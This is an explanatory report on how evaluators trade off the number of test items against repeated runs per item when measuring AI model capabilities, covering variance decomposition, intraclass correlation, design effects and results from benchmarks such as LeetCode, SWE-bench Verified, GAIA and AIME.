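# Few items sampled many times or many items sampled once: what each design shows in AI capability evaluation

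## What do items and runs measure?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or a simulated company network to break into, then grades the results and reports the share of successes. Models often solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the evaluator has to decide how many tasks to use and how many times to repeat each one. Each attempt costs money and takes computing time. A budget of 400 attempts allows 400 tasks tried once, or 10 tasks tried 40 times each. Both plans produce a success rate over 400 attempts, but the first covers more of the tasks the model might face, while the second measures more precisely how often the model succeeds at each of the 10 tasks.

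Both designs are in use. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, asks each model 3,000 factual questions once each, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead reports ten attempts per model at a simulated attack on a company network (a "cyber range") in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts at Zero Energy, the harder range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Other tests fall between the two designs. Artificial Analysis, for example, gives models five attempts at each of 40 hard science problems. The most repetition among these examples is in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which describes 52 runs of a single coding task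 for each configuration tested.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union. Its *Best Practice* advises evaluators to choose numbers of items and trials that balance budget against statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference.

### Scores and their uncertainty

An *item* is one question, task or test environment. A *run* is one independent attempt by a model at one item. With n items and r runs per item, the evaluator makes n × r runs. A model's *item success rate*, written p, is the probability that it solves a given item on one run. Evaluators can't observe p directly and can only estimate it from runs. If a model solves an item on 28 of 40 runs, p is probably near 0.7. One success on a single run is much weaker evidence, since it could easily happen whether p is 0.95 or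 0.4.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) writes the result of a run as s = x + ε, where x is the model's average result over endless attempts at the item and ε is the chance part of this attempt. On a pass/fail item, x is p, the probability of success. If p is 0.7, the chance part is +0.3 for a success (scored 1) and −0.7 for a failure (scored 0). Over many runs, these chance parts average out to about zero.

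The *score* is the average result over all runs. *Variance* measures how widely a result scatters, as the average squared distance from its mean. For one pass/fail run the variance is p(1 − p). That comes to 0.25 when p is one half, 0.21 when p is 0.7, and zero when the model always or never solves the item. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance of the score itself, and gives the typical distance between the score and the true value that the evaluator is trying to estimate. For n unrelated pass/fail items tried once each, with a score of s̄, the formula is

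SE = √( s̄(1 − s̄) / n ).

A model that scores 70% on 400 such items has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or about 2.3 percentage points. A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so here it runs from 65.5% to 74.5%. If many evaluators repeated the exercise and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

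### Why the same model gives different results

A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called the decoder picks one. Raising the decoder's *sampling temperature* makes it pick less probable tokens more often, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how a one-token difference can grow in an agent, a model that works in a loop with tools. The different token can lead to a different search query or code edit. The tool then returns a different result, which becomes part of the input to the next step.

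Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that runs of the same coding agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different solution strategies. Runs have more chances to diverge on long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, three runs of one model on one task produced very different scores, one of them zero. The variance was highest on complex tasks that spanned several applications and lowest on simple operations in one application.

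Variation of this kind is common but far from universal. In the same benchmark, the model Doubao scored 0.10 on an expense-reimbursement task in all three runs. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of a recent model, Astra at low effort, on each of 50 computer tasks. On 48 of them, all five runs earned the same score. How much the score varies by chance depends on the combination of model and item, and an evaluator who runs each item only once cannot measure it.

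Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but leaves at least two other sources of variation.

One source of variation between runs is arithmetic on the provider's servers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number before subtracting that number loses the 0.1 to rounding. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual user controls. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when the top two are nearly tied.

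The company tested the explanation by asking an open model, Qwen3-235B, about the physicist Richard Feynman a thousand times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the company replaced the server's routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all thousand texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42, which gives providers a reason to leave the variation in. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that when the decoder does sample, such noise hardly matters for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but matters substantially for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

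The other source of variation is outside the model. A web page changes between runs, a database returns a different row, or a request times out. Programmers can fix the decoder's random draws by setting a *seed*, the number from which the software generates them, but as Hydari and Iqbal point out, a seed cannot keep a web page unchanged. Evaluators can remove part of this variation by using recorded tool outputs or frozen copies of the environment, but they then measure the model under more repeatable conditions than people will use it in.

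Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores still vary between runs at temperature zero. They ran three open models in two scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), ten times each, on the 500 programming tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. At temperature zero, one combination's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs. The spread was no smaller at temperature zero than at the developer's recommended temperature in any of the six combinations. These models are much weaker than today's best, so the size of the spread may differ for newer models, but the mechanisms behind it apply to any model on a shared server with live tools.

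Lowering the temperature can also change the quantity being measured. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero in the same scaffold. Miller advises against the practice for this reason, unless the evaluator wants to know about the model at the new temperature. Miller's example is a true/false test on which the model's probability of answering correctly varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, giving an expected score of two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always answers a question correctly if that probability was above one half and always incorrectly otherwise, so the score rises to three quarters. This removes the randomness within each question, but it shifts the score and makes the questions differ far more from one another.

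### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The "true value" in the confidence interval described above can refer to either of two quantities. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish them in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-3). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's expected score on exactly the items in the test, which is the average of its success rates on those items. *Generalized accuracy* is its expected score on all potential items similar to those in the test.

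Suppose a model always solves five of ten items and never solves the other five. Running each item forty times gives 200 successes in 400 runs, and repeating the experiment would give the same result. The benchmark accuracy is therefore 50%, with practically no uncertainty. The same data give only a rough estimate of generalized accuracy across the class of items, because another ten items from that class could easily have included three that the model can solve, or seven. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 points, the same as with one run per item. Running 400 different items from the class once each would have reduced it to 2.5 points.

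Suppose instead that the model has a 50% chance of solving each item in the class. Then it doesn't matter which items the evaluator picked, and 40 runs on each of 10 items give the same standard error, 2.5 percentage points, as one run on each of 400 items. Real tests lie between these extremes, so their uncertainty comes partly from the choice of items and partly from the runs.

In the broad design, one run on each of 400 items gives a fair estimate of benchmark accuracy for those 400. But a single run cannot show whether a failed item has a success rate of zero or 0.6. The evaluator therefore cannot separate scatter caused by differences between items from scatter between runs. Because the items are fixed, only the scatter between runs makes benchmark accuracy uncertain, but the evaluator has to report an interval wide enough to cover both.

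Keller and colleagues tested this reasoning on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks such as spotting invalid arguments) and Global-MMLU Lite (multiple-choice questions in many languages). NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares the resulting intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of items. This gives an interval that is much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it treats differences in difficulty between items as chance. Using the repeated trials on each item gives a far narrower interval.

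For generalized accuracy, the usual calculation is valid, and more trials per item narrow the interval somewhat. The narrowest intervals came from a *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty, treating the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about the data that the evaluator can only partly check.

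Whichever method the evaluator uses, valid intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. As a result, NIST notes, some pairs of models may differ significantly (by more than chance would readily produce) in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For example, suppose model A always solves seven of ten items, and model B always solves five of those seven and none of the rest. A is better on these ten items, and further runs will confirm it. But only two items provide evidence that A is better on other items. If two equally good models disagreed on just two items, one of them would solve both half the time.

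Which of the two quantities matters depends partly on the purpose of the evaluation. A developer who wants to know whether an update has broken a fixed list of tasks needs only benchmark accuracy. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) argues that the quantity of interest is usually the average over all possible questions, since conclusions about it should hold on a new test with the same mix of difficulty.

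That ambition requires assuming, as Miller does, that the items are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population of questions, but test writers seldom choose items at random. The interval accounts for chance in which items were drawn, but not for bias in what the writers chose to include. NIST's results give some reason to worry about such bias. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models, so a set meant as a sample of hard questions may be a sample of something else. NIST lets evaluators choose the measure but asks them to state explicitly which one a reported score estimates.

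## How do items and runs add to a score's uncertainty?

Suppose a model always solves 35% of a large class of items, never solves another 35%, and solves each of the remaining 30% on half of its runs, so its average success rate is 50%. An evaluator has 400 runs with which to estimate this average, the model's generalized accuracy. Drawing 400 items and running each once gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while drawing 10 items and running each 40 times gives 13.3 points. For benchmark accuracy, however, the standard error is about 1.4 points under both plans.

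### Two sources of variance

Draw one item at random from the class and run the model on it once. The result depends on which item the evaluator drew, since success rates differ, and on chance in the run itself. The *law of total variance*, a standard theorem of probability, splits the variance of the result accordingly:

Var(result) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)].

Here E is the average over all items in the class. Var(p), the *between-item variance* σ²_b, measures how much success rates differ from item to item. E[p(1 − p)], the *within-item variance* σ²_w, measures how much a single run's result varies by chance, averaged over items.

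In the example, 70% of the items have a success rate of 0 or 1. These rates are 0.5 from the mean, a squared distance of 0.25, while the other items' rates equal the mean. So σ²_b = 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175. Chance affects the results only on the 30% of items that the model solves half the time. For those, p(1 − p) is 0.25, so σ²_w = 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075.

The two variances add up to 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss. For pass/fail items the sum always equals μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean success rate, because Var(p) = E[p²] − μ² and E[p(1 − p)] = μ − E[p²]. Two sets of items with the same mean therefore have the same total variance, but can differ in how much of it is between items and how much is within them. NIST found such a difference between two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models' results varied less between runs of the same question, and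 more between questions, on word problems about small tables of data than on questions about invalid arguments. Repeated runs would therefore reduce a score's uncertainty more on the questions about arguments.

### From one run to a mean score

When an evaluator runs an item r times and averages the results, the chance variance falls from p(1 − p) to p(1 − p)/r, because the average of r independent results has 1/r of the variance of a single result. More runs don't change the item's success rate p. For a randomly drawn item, the average result therefore has variance σ²_b + σ²_w/r.

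The score is the average over n items. If the evaluator drew them independently, averaging divides the variance by n:

Var(score) = (σ²_b + σ²_w/r) / n = σ²_b/n + σ²_w/(nr).

The variance of a score as an estimate of generalized accuracy is the sum of an item term and a run term. The *item term*, σ²_b/n, shrinks only when the evaluator adds items. The *run term*, σ²_w/(nr), depends on the total number of runs, so it shrinks equally whether extra runs go to new items or old ones. A run on a new item therefore reduces both terms.

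Benchmark accuracy involves no draw of items, so the item term disappears, which leaves

Var(score) = σ²_w/(nr),

where σ²_w is now the average of p(1 − p) over the items in the test. In the example, the standard errors come to:

| Items × runs per item | Standard error for generalized accuracy | Standard error for benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 2.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 40 × 10 | 6.8 points | 1.4 points |
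| 10 × 40 | 13.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 4 × 100 | 21.0 points | 1.4 points |

All four plans have the same run term because they all use 400 runs. The item term grows a hundredfold from the first row to the last. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) works through a similar case with 400 runs and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance. In that case, running 100 items four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 items 40 times each.

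The 1.4 points is a typical value for tests drawn from this class. A particular set of four items might contain none that the model solves half the time, and its score would then have no run noise. If the model solved each of the four half the time, the standard error would be 2.5 points.

Each row also refers to a different test. After 100 runs on each of 4 items, the evaluator knows precisely how well the model does on those 4. But the target is often a longer list, such as a published benchmark of 400 items of which the evaluator can set up only 40. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the variance for this case, which again includes the item term, multiplied by the share of the benchmark that the evaluator left out. Running 40 of the 400 items ten times each gives a standard error of 6.4 points for accuracy on the full list, compared with 1.4 points for running all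 400 once. So even when the benchmark is fixed, that is no reason to prefer repeating items while others remain untried.

The formulas assume that runs on the same item are independent given the item's success rate. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of repeated runs on 99 programming problems, notes that caching by the model's provider would break this assumption. If the provider stored the first answer and returned it 39 more times, the evaluator would see no variation and have only one run's worth of information.

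### What 400 runs are worth

In the plan with 10 items and 40 runs each, an evaluator might pool the runs, treating all 400 results as if they came from different items. For a score of 50%, that gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 45% to 55%.

This pooled interval is wrong for both kinds of accuracy. For generalized accuracy, which covers the wider class of items, the standard error is 13.3 points, so the correct interval runs from about 24% to 76% and is 5.3 times as wide as the pooled one. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the ten items in the test, the correct interval runs from about 47% to 53%. The pooled interval is 1.8 times as wide as that.

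The *intraclass correlation*, written ρ, makes it possible to predict the size of these errors. It is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between items:

ρ = σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_w).

In the example, ρ = 0.175/0.25 = 0.7. This ratio is also the correlation between two runs on the same randomly drawn item. The runs share a success rate, so if one succeeds, the other probably will too. At ρ = 1 the second run always matches the first, and at ρ = 0 the first run gives no information about the second.

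Dividing the correct variance for generalized accuracy by the pooled one gives the *design effect*, a measure that the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965:

[(σ²_b + σ²_w/r)/n] / [(σ²_b + σ²_w)/(nr)] = 1 + (r − 1)ρ.

With 40 runs per item, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.7 = 28.3, so the pooled standard error was too small by a factor of √28.3, or 5.3. For benchmark accuracy, the pooled standard error is instead too large, by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ). This factor is 1.8 in the example and does not depend on the number of runs.

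Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of single-run items that would give the same precision for generalized accuracy. Here it is 400/28.3, or about 14, so the 390 repeat runs added about as much precision as four extra items would have. As r grows, the effective sample size approaches n/ρ, which is 10/0.7 = 14.3, so any number of further runs on these ten items would add almost nothing. The effective sample size is 55 for the 40 × 10 plan and less than 6 for the 4 × 100 plan.

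The same arithmetic applies when medical researchers recruit patients in clusters, such as the patients of one clinic. According to *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, an intraclass correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the standard error by 1.04 with 10 patients per cluster, by 1.41 with 100 and by 3.31 with 1,000. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all patients in a cluster are identical, measuring a second one is of no use. Tests with groups of related items need the same correction. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark of industrial maintenance questions, has about 45 questions per underlying rule and a design effect of about 40.

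To test how often pooled intervals fail, Zhou and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models, with 99 problems, five runs per problem, and success rates based on their real results. The pooled 95% interval contained the generalized accuracy in only 60% to 72% of the datasets, depending on the model. It contained the benchmark accuracy in nearly all of them, because it was far too wide for that purpose. With more repetition, such as the 10 items and 40 runs each in the example above, the pooled interval would contain the generalized accuracy less than a third of the time.

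*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, links this mistake to what the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert called "sacrificial pseudoreplication", which means counting repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they came from separate units. The mistake also appears in work on the statistics of evaluation. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend the pooled formula for confidence intervals, but a few pages later they derive the correct variance, with separate terms for items and runs. The intervals they report for their own experiments are wide enough to match the correct calculation.

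They also grade the intraclass correlation (ρ) as a measure of reliability, calling values of 0.75 or more good and values below 0.5 poor. These labels are useful to someone who plans to rerun the same test, since a high ρ means the second score will be close to the first. They are a poor guide to how well a score represents the wider class of items. With 400 items run once each and a mean of 50%, the standard error for generalized accuracy is 2.5 points whatever ρ is. With repeated runs, the standard error is larger when ρ is high, because each repeat adds less information.

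### The limit on repetition

With a fixed set of items, adding runs pushes the variance for generalized accuracy down towards σ²_b/n but never below it. The variance with one run per item is (σ²_b + σ²_w)/n. Repetition can therefore reduce the variance by at most a factor of

1 + σ²_w/σ²_b,

which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. It equals 1/ρ. In the example it is 1.43, so unlimited repetition would cut the variance by 30% and the standard error by 16%. Ten items run once each have a standard error of 15.8 points. Forty runs per item bring it down to 13.3, and no number of runs can bring it below 13.2.

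The first few runs per item achieve most of the reduction in variance that repeated runs can provide. With r runs per item, the reduction is a fraction 1 − 1/r of the largest possible, whatever the value of ρ. Two runs give half of it, four give three quarters and ten give 90%.

Statisticians have long used this decomposition, but Miller brought it into AI evaluation in 2024, together with the advice to resample answers. Miller's formula is the one above, with K for the number of runs per question. Miller notes that the simplest way to reduce the variance is to add questions. When that isn't possible, Miller recommends running each question several times, until σ²_w/K is much smaller than σ²_b, after which further runs have little effect. The evaluator should then average the runs on each question and compute the standard error from those averages. Anthropic adds that Inspect, an open-source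 evaluation framework, does this correctly when the evaluator sets the number of repeats through its "epochs" parameter.

Miller illustrates the advice with a test whose questions have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. On this test σ²_b is 1/12 and σ²_w is 1/6, so the ceiling is 3. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More runs can never reduce it by more than two thirds. Repetition helps more here than in the 400-run example because most questions have intermediate success rates. When a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails a question, a second run seldom gives new information.

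For some tests, evaluators can remove the run term without repeating any questions. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token and no prior reasoning, the evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the score for that question. Miller recommends this where the software exposes the probabilities. It gives the same precision as infinitely many runs, and in the 400 × 1 plan it would lower the standard error for generalized accuracy from 2.5 to 2.1 points. It doesn't work for agents or for models that reason at length before answering, because their chance of success depends on the many long token sequences they could produce.

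### Names for the two variances

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses Miller's decomposition but shortens the names to *data noise* for differences between questions and *prediction noise* for differences between answers to one question. Zhou and colleagues use *epistemic* and *aleatoric*, which philosophers and statisticians use for uncertainty from limited knowledge and from chance, respectively.

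| Source | Between-item variance, σ²_b | Within-item variance, σ²_w |
|---|---|---|
| Miller | variance of the conditional mean | mean conditional variance |
| Wang | data variance, data noise | prediction variance, prediction noise |
| Zhou and colleagues | epistemic component | aleatoric component |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | between-query variance | within-query variance |
| NIST | between-question component | within-question component |

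Wang's "data noise" corresponds to Zhou's epistemic component, since by "data" Wang means the choice of questions. Readers may match it with the aleatoric component instead because, as *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) explains, machine learning more widely usually uses "aleatoric" for uncertainty in the data and "epistemic" for uncertainty in the model.

Wang also calls data noise irreducible, and Miller calls σ²_b immutable. Both are right about σ²_b itself, which is a property of the model and the class of items. But it contributes σ²_b/n to a score's uncertainty, which an evaluator can reduce by adding items.

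Zhou and colleagues add that if the evaluator cares only about the items in the test, σ²_b describes how widely the items' success rates differ and is no longer a source of uncertainty, epistemic or otherwise.

### Estimating the variances from data

To use these formulas, an evaluator must estimate σ²_b and σ²_w from the runs, which requires at least two runs on some of the items. Suppose 400 randomly drawn items are run once each. A model that solves every item half the time (σ²_b = 0) and one that always solves half the items and never the rest (σ²_w = 0) would both produce results that look like 400 tosses of a fair coin.

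With one run per item, an evaluator can estimate the sum of the two variances, which is all the standard error of generalized accuracy requires in the 400 × 1 plan. The intraclass correlation, the variance ceiling and the standard error for benchmark accuracy remain unknown. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use language models as judges, addresses the same problem in a more complex design. It concludes that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor" and therefore uses three runs.

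With r runs per item, let p̂ be the observed share of successes on an item. Zhou and colleagues give estimators for both variances:

estimate of σ²_w = average over items of [r/(r − 1)] × p̂(1 − p̂),

estimate of σ²_b = s²(p̂) − (estimate of σ²_w)/r,

where s²(p̂) is the sample variance of the observed shares, computed with n − 1 in the denominator. Both estimators are *unbiased*, meaning that they are correct on average over many repetitions.

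The factor r/(r − 1) is needed because p̂ comes from the same few runs whose scatter the evaluator wants to measure, which makes p̂(1 − p̂) too small on average. Suppose an item has a true success rate of one half and is run twice. Half the time the runs agree, so p̂ is 0 or 1 and p̂(1 − p̂) is zero. The other half of the time p̂ is 0.5 and the product is 0.25. The average is 0.125, half the true value of 0.25, and multiplying by 2/(2 − 1) corrects it. With one run, p̂(1 − p̂) is always zero and the factor is undefined.

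The estimate of σ²_b needs the subtraction because observed shares differ between items partly by chance. In the running example with two runs per item, s²(p̂) would average 0.175 + 0.075/2 = 0.2125, about a fifth too high. Testing more items doesn't reduce this bias, because the same bias affects every item. Wang measured the error using real answers to MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics questions. With five answers per question and no correction, estimates of the between-item variance of the difference between two models were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

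The same bias appears to explain a pattern in the results of Mustahsan and colleagues, who estimate σ²_b from the observed shares without the subtraction. They tested GPT-4o with web search on the easiest level of GAIA, a test whose questions require tools and several steps. Their estimate of the intraclass correlation falls from 0.648 with two runs to 0.561 with 64. If the variances they measured with 64 runs are about right, omitting the subtraction would by itself produce an estimate of about 0.64 with two runs. They advise evaluators to collect 8 to 32 runs, until the estimate stabilizes. The subtraction would remove much of this decline, though estimates from few runs would still be imprecise.

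That imprecision can be large. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the variance ceiling from two runs per problem, the 95% confidence interval had a median width of 0.54, compared with 0.33 for five runs. The estimate of σ²_b can also be negative when the true value is close to zero. Their method sets negative estimates to zero, though none occurred for the 16 models they tested.

Some evaluators run the whole benchmark several times and measure how much the total score varies. Wang shows that this wastes most of the information. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs each, estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on item-by-item results. Five runs give only five total scores to compare, while the item-level method compares runs within each of the 100 items.

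The spread of total scores also measures only the run term. For example, the ranges that Bjarnason and colleagues found over ten runs of SWE-bench Verified do not measure how the scores would change with 500 other tasks. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line agents, for basing its confidence intervals on this kind of spread. With fewer than 100 tasks, the item term these intervals omit can be large.

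## How large are the two sources in current models?

When a commercial model attempts a recent programming problem once, about three quarters of the variance in the result comes from differences between problems and one quarter from chance in the run. Zhou and colleagues measured these shares in March and April 2026 on 16 models from five providers. Studies of agents and of contest mathematics mostly point to similar shares, but in a few cases chance accounts for at least half of the variance.

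### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues took the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and dropped one that had missing responses. Each of 16 models wrote Python solutions to the other 99 problems, five times with detailed instructions and five times with minimal ones, for a total of 15,840 runs. A solution passed if LeetCode's automated judge accepted it after running it on hidden test cases. Two of the models ran under inconsistent or uncontrollable settings, so the medians below cover the other 14.

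With the detailed instructions, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.95 for Qwen-Turbo, with a median of 0.74. The variance ceiling ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 23%. An evaluator could narrow the median model's interval by the same 14% by adding 34 new problems and running each once.

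Repetition achieves so little here because, on average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems. The wording of the instructions made little difference, and the median ceiling was 1.29 with the minimal version.

In these data, the pooled interval, which treats a model's 495 runs as if they came from 495 problems, was too narrow for generalized accuracy by a median factor of 2.05 and too wide for benchmark accuracy by a median factor of 1.96. Qwen-Turbo's pooled interval was 8.4 percentage points wide. The correct widths were 18.6 points for generalized accuracy and 1.9 points for benchmark accuracy.

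Some public leaderboards use the pooled calculation. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on mathematics competitions, collects four answers per question and computes its accuracy intervals from the total number of answers.

Zhou and colleagues then ranked the 16 models and tested which adjacent pairs the data could separate. They redrew the 99 problems at random with replacement 2,000 times, using the same draw for every model, and counted how often the higher-ranked model in each pair stayed ahead. At the 95% level, they could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs, including those among the top three models. GPT-4.1 stayed ahead of the smaller GPT-4.1-mini in only 57% of the draws. The three pairs they could separate were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart, and no other pair was more than 5.5 points apart.

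Some of the pairs that are unresolved for generalized accuracy differ clearly on these 99 problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 48.7%. The standard error of the difference in benchmark accuracy is about 1.5 points, based on the run variances that Zhou and colleagues report, so the gap is about three standard errors. Sonnet is almost certainly better on this set, but the set is too small to show that it is better on recent LeetCode problems in general.

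Zhou and colleagues warn against applying their numbers to other settings. They used one benchmark and a sampling temperature of 0.3, lower than the 0.6 to 1.0 common in studies of repeated attempts. Most of the benchmark's problems were either easy or impossible for a given model, and a test with more problems of medium difficulty would have a higher ceiling. They also chose the problems by date rather than at random from a defined population. The judge adds some run noise because the same program can finish within the time limit on one submission and exceed it on the next, and 7.3% of runs failed by exceeding the limit.

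### Agents

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation research group METR, shows how consistent an agent is from run to run. METR estimates how long tasks take a human expert, and defines a model's *time horizon* as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

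A 50% success rate at this task length is therefore mostly a mixture of tasks that GPT-5 can do and tasks that it can't. If GPT-5 solved each of the tasks with mixed results on half its runs, the intraclass correlation would be 0.67. If its success rates on those tasks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation would be 0.78. Both values are close to the LeetCode median. The true values may be somewhat lower, because METR normally makes six runs per task, and a model with a 90% success rate on a task will succeed on all six more than half the time.

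Bjarnason and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified runs allow a similar count for programming agents. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview would solve 52.9% of the 500 tasks at least once in five runs and 15.5% in all five, so it would get the same result every time on 62.6% of tasks. For the stronger Devstral-2 in another scaffold, that share is 72.9%. Both are below the LeetCode average of 79.7%, so repeating tasks would help somewhat more with these agents than on LeetCode.

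Much of this noise averages out over the 500 tasks. In the 12 configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of the total score between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, the difference between two runs of the same agent has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A developer who runs an old and a new version once each can easily measure a two-point improvement even if both versions perform equally well on average.

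Mustahsan and colleagues directly estimated the intraclass correlation for agents on GAIA and FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents. They ran most models 64 times per question, enough to make the bias in their estimator negligible. The table compares some of their results with those for three of the LeetCode models. The last column gives the most that repetition could reduce the standard error for generalized accuracy.

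| Test | Model | Mean score | Intraclass correlation | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode | Qwen-Turbo | 35% | 0.95 | 2% |
| LeetCode | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49% | 0.73 | 15% |
| LeetCode | Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.59 | 23% |
| GAIA, easiest level | GPT-5 with search | 62% | 0.77 | 12% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-5 with search | 44% | 0.63 | 21% |
| GAIA, hardest level | GPT-4o with search | 7% | 0.30 | 45% |
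| FRAMES | GPT-4o with search | 64% | 0.74 | 14% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 with search | 77% | 0.50 | 30% |

GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-4o on FRAMES but less consistent. The time limit may explain part of the inconsistency. Mustahsan and colleagues stopped any query still running after 120 seconds and counted it as wrong, so a model that reasons for longer could time out on some runs. The correlations are rough because the FRAMES figures come from 50 questions and the hardest level of GAIA has only 26.

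All these calculations assume that chance affects each item separately. If a provider's servers behaved differently from one day to the next, a model might do better or worse on every item at once, and running more items on the same day would not average that out. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested for such effects by repeating each configuration 30 times, across 12 models, ten prompting and search strategies, and six benchmarks. Whole-run effects explained only about 1% of the variance. Benchmarks, systems, items and other factors left about a quarter unexplained, which includes the chance variation on single items. That quarter is not directly comparable with the quarter on LeetCode, because the total variance here also includes differences between systems and between benchmarks.

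Items can also differ by group. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro on 387 scenarios across various applications, with 20 runs for each sampled configuration. Even with thousands of runs, the confidence intervals for individual applications were wide.

### Thirty-question mathematics tests

Developers often report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest with 30 questions a year. Each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so scores vary widely from run to run. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran small open models ten times each on the 2024 questions (*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, 2025). Among models that scored between 20% and 55%, the standard deviation of a model's score between runs was 3.1 to 8.9 points, with a median of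 4.8.

The standard deviations reported for a related experiment with 20 runs per model are 5 to 15 points. But the standard deviation of a score on 30 independent pass/fail questions cannot exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably the gaps between the best and worst runs.

These swings are far larger than those on SWE-bench Verified, mainly because there are fewer items. The chance variation per item is about the same on both benchmarks. If an agent's score varies by 1.5 points over 500 tasks, it would vary by about 6 points over 30 tasks of the same kind.

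Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise at the expected rate. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points for averages of 16 runs, 1.2 for 32 runs and 0.7 for 64. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), averages of 32 runs still varied by 0.7 to 1.2 points on the same test. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

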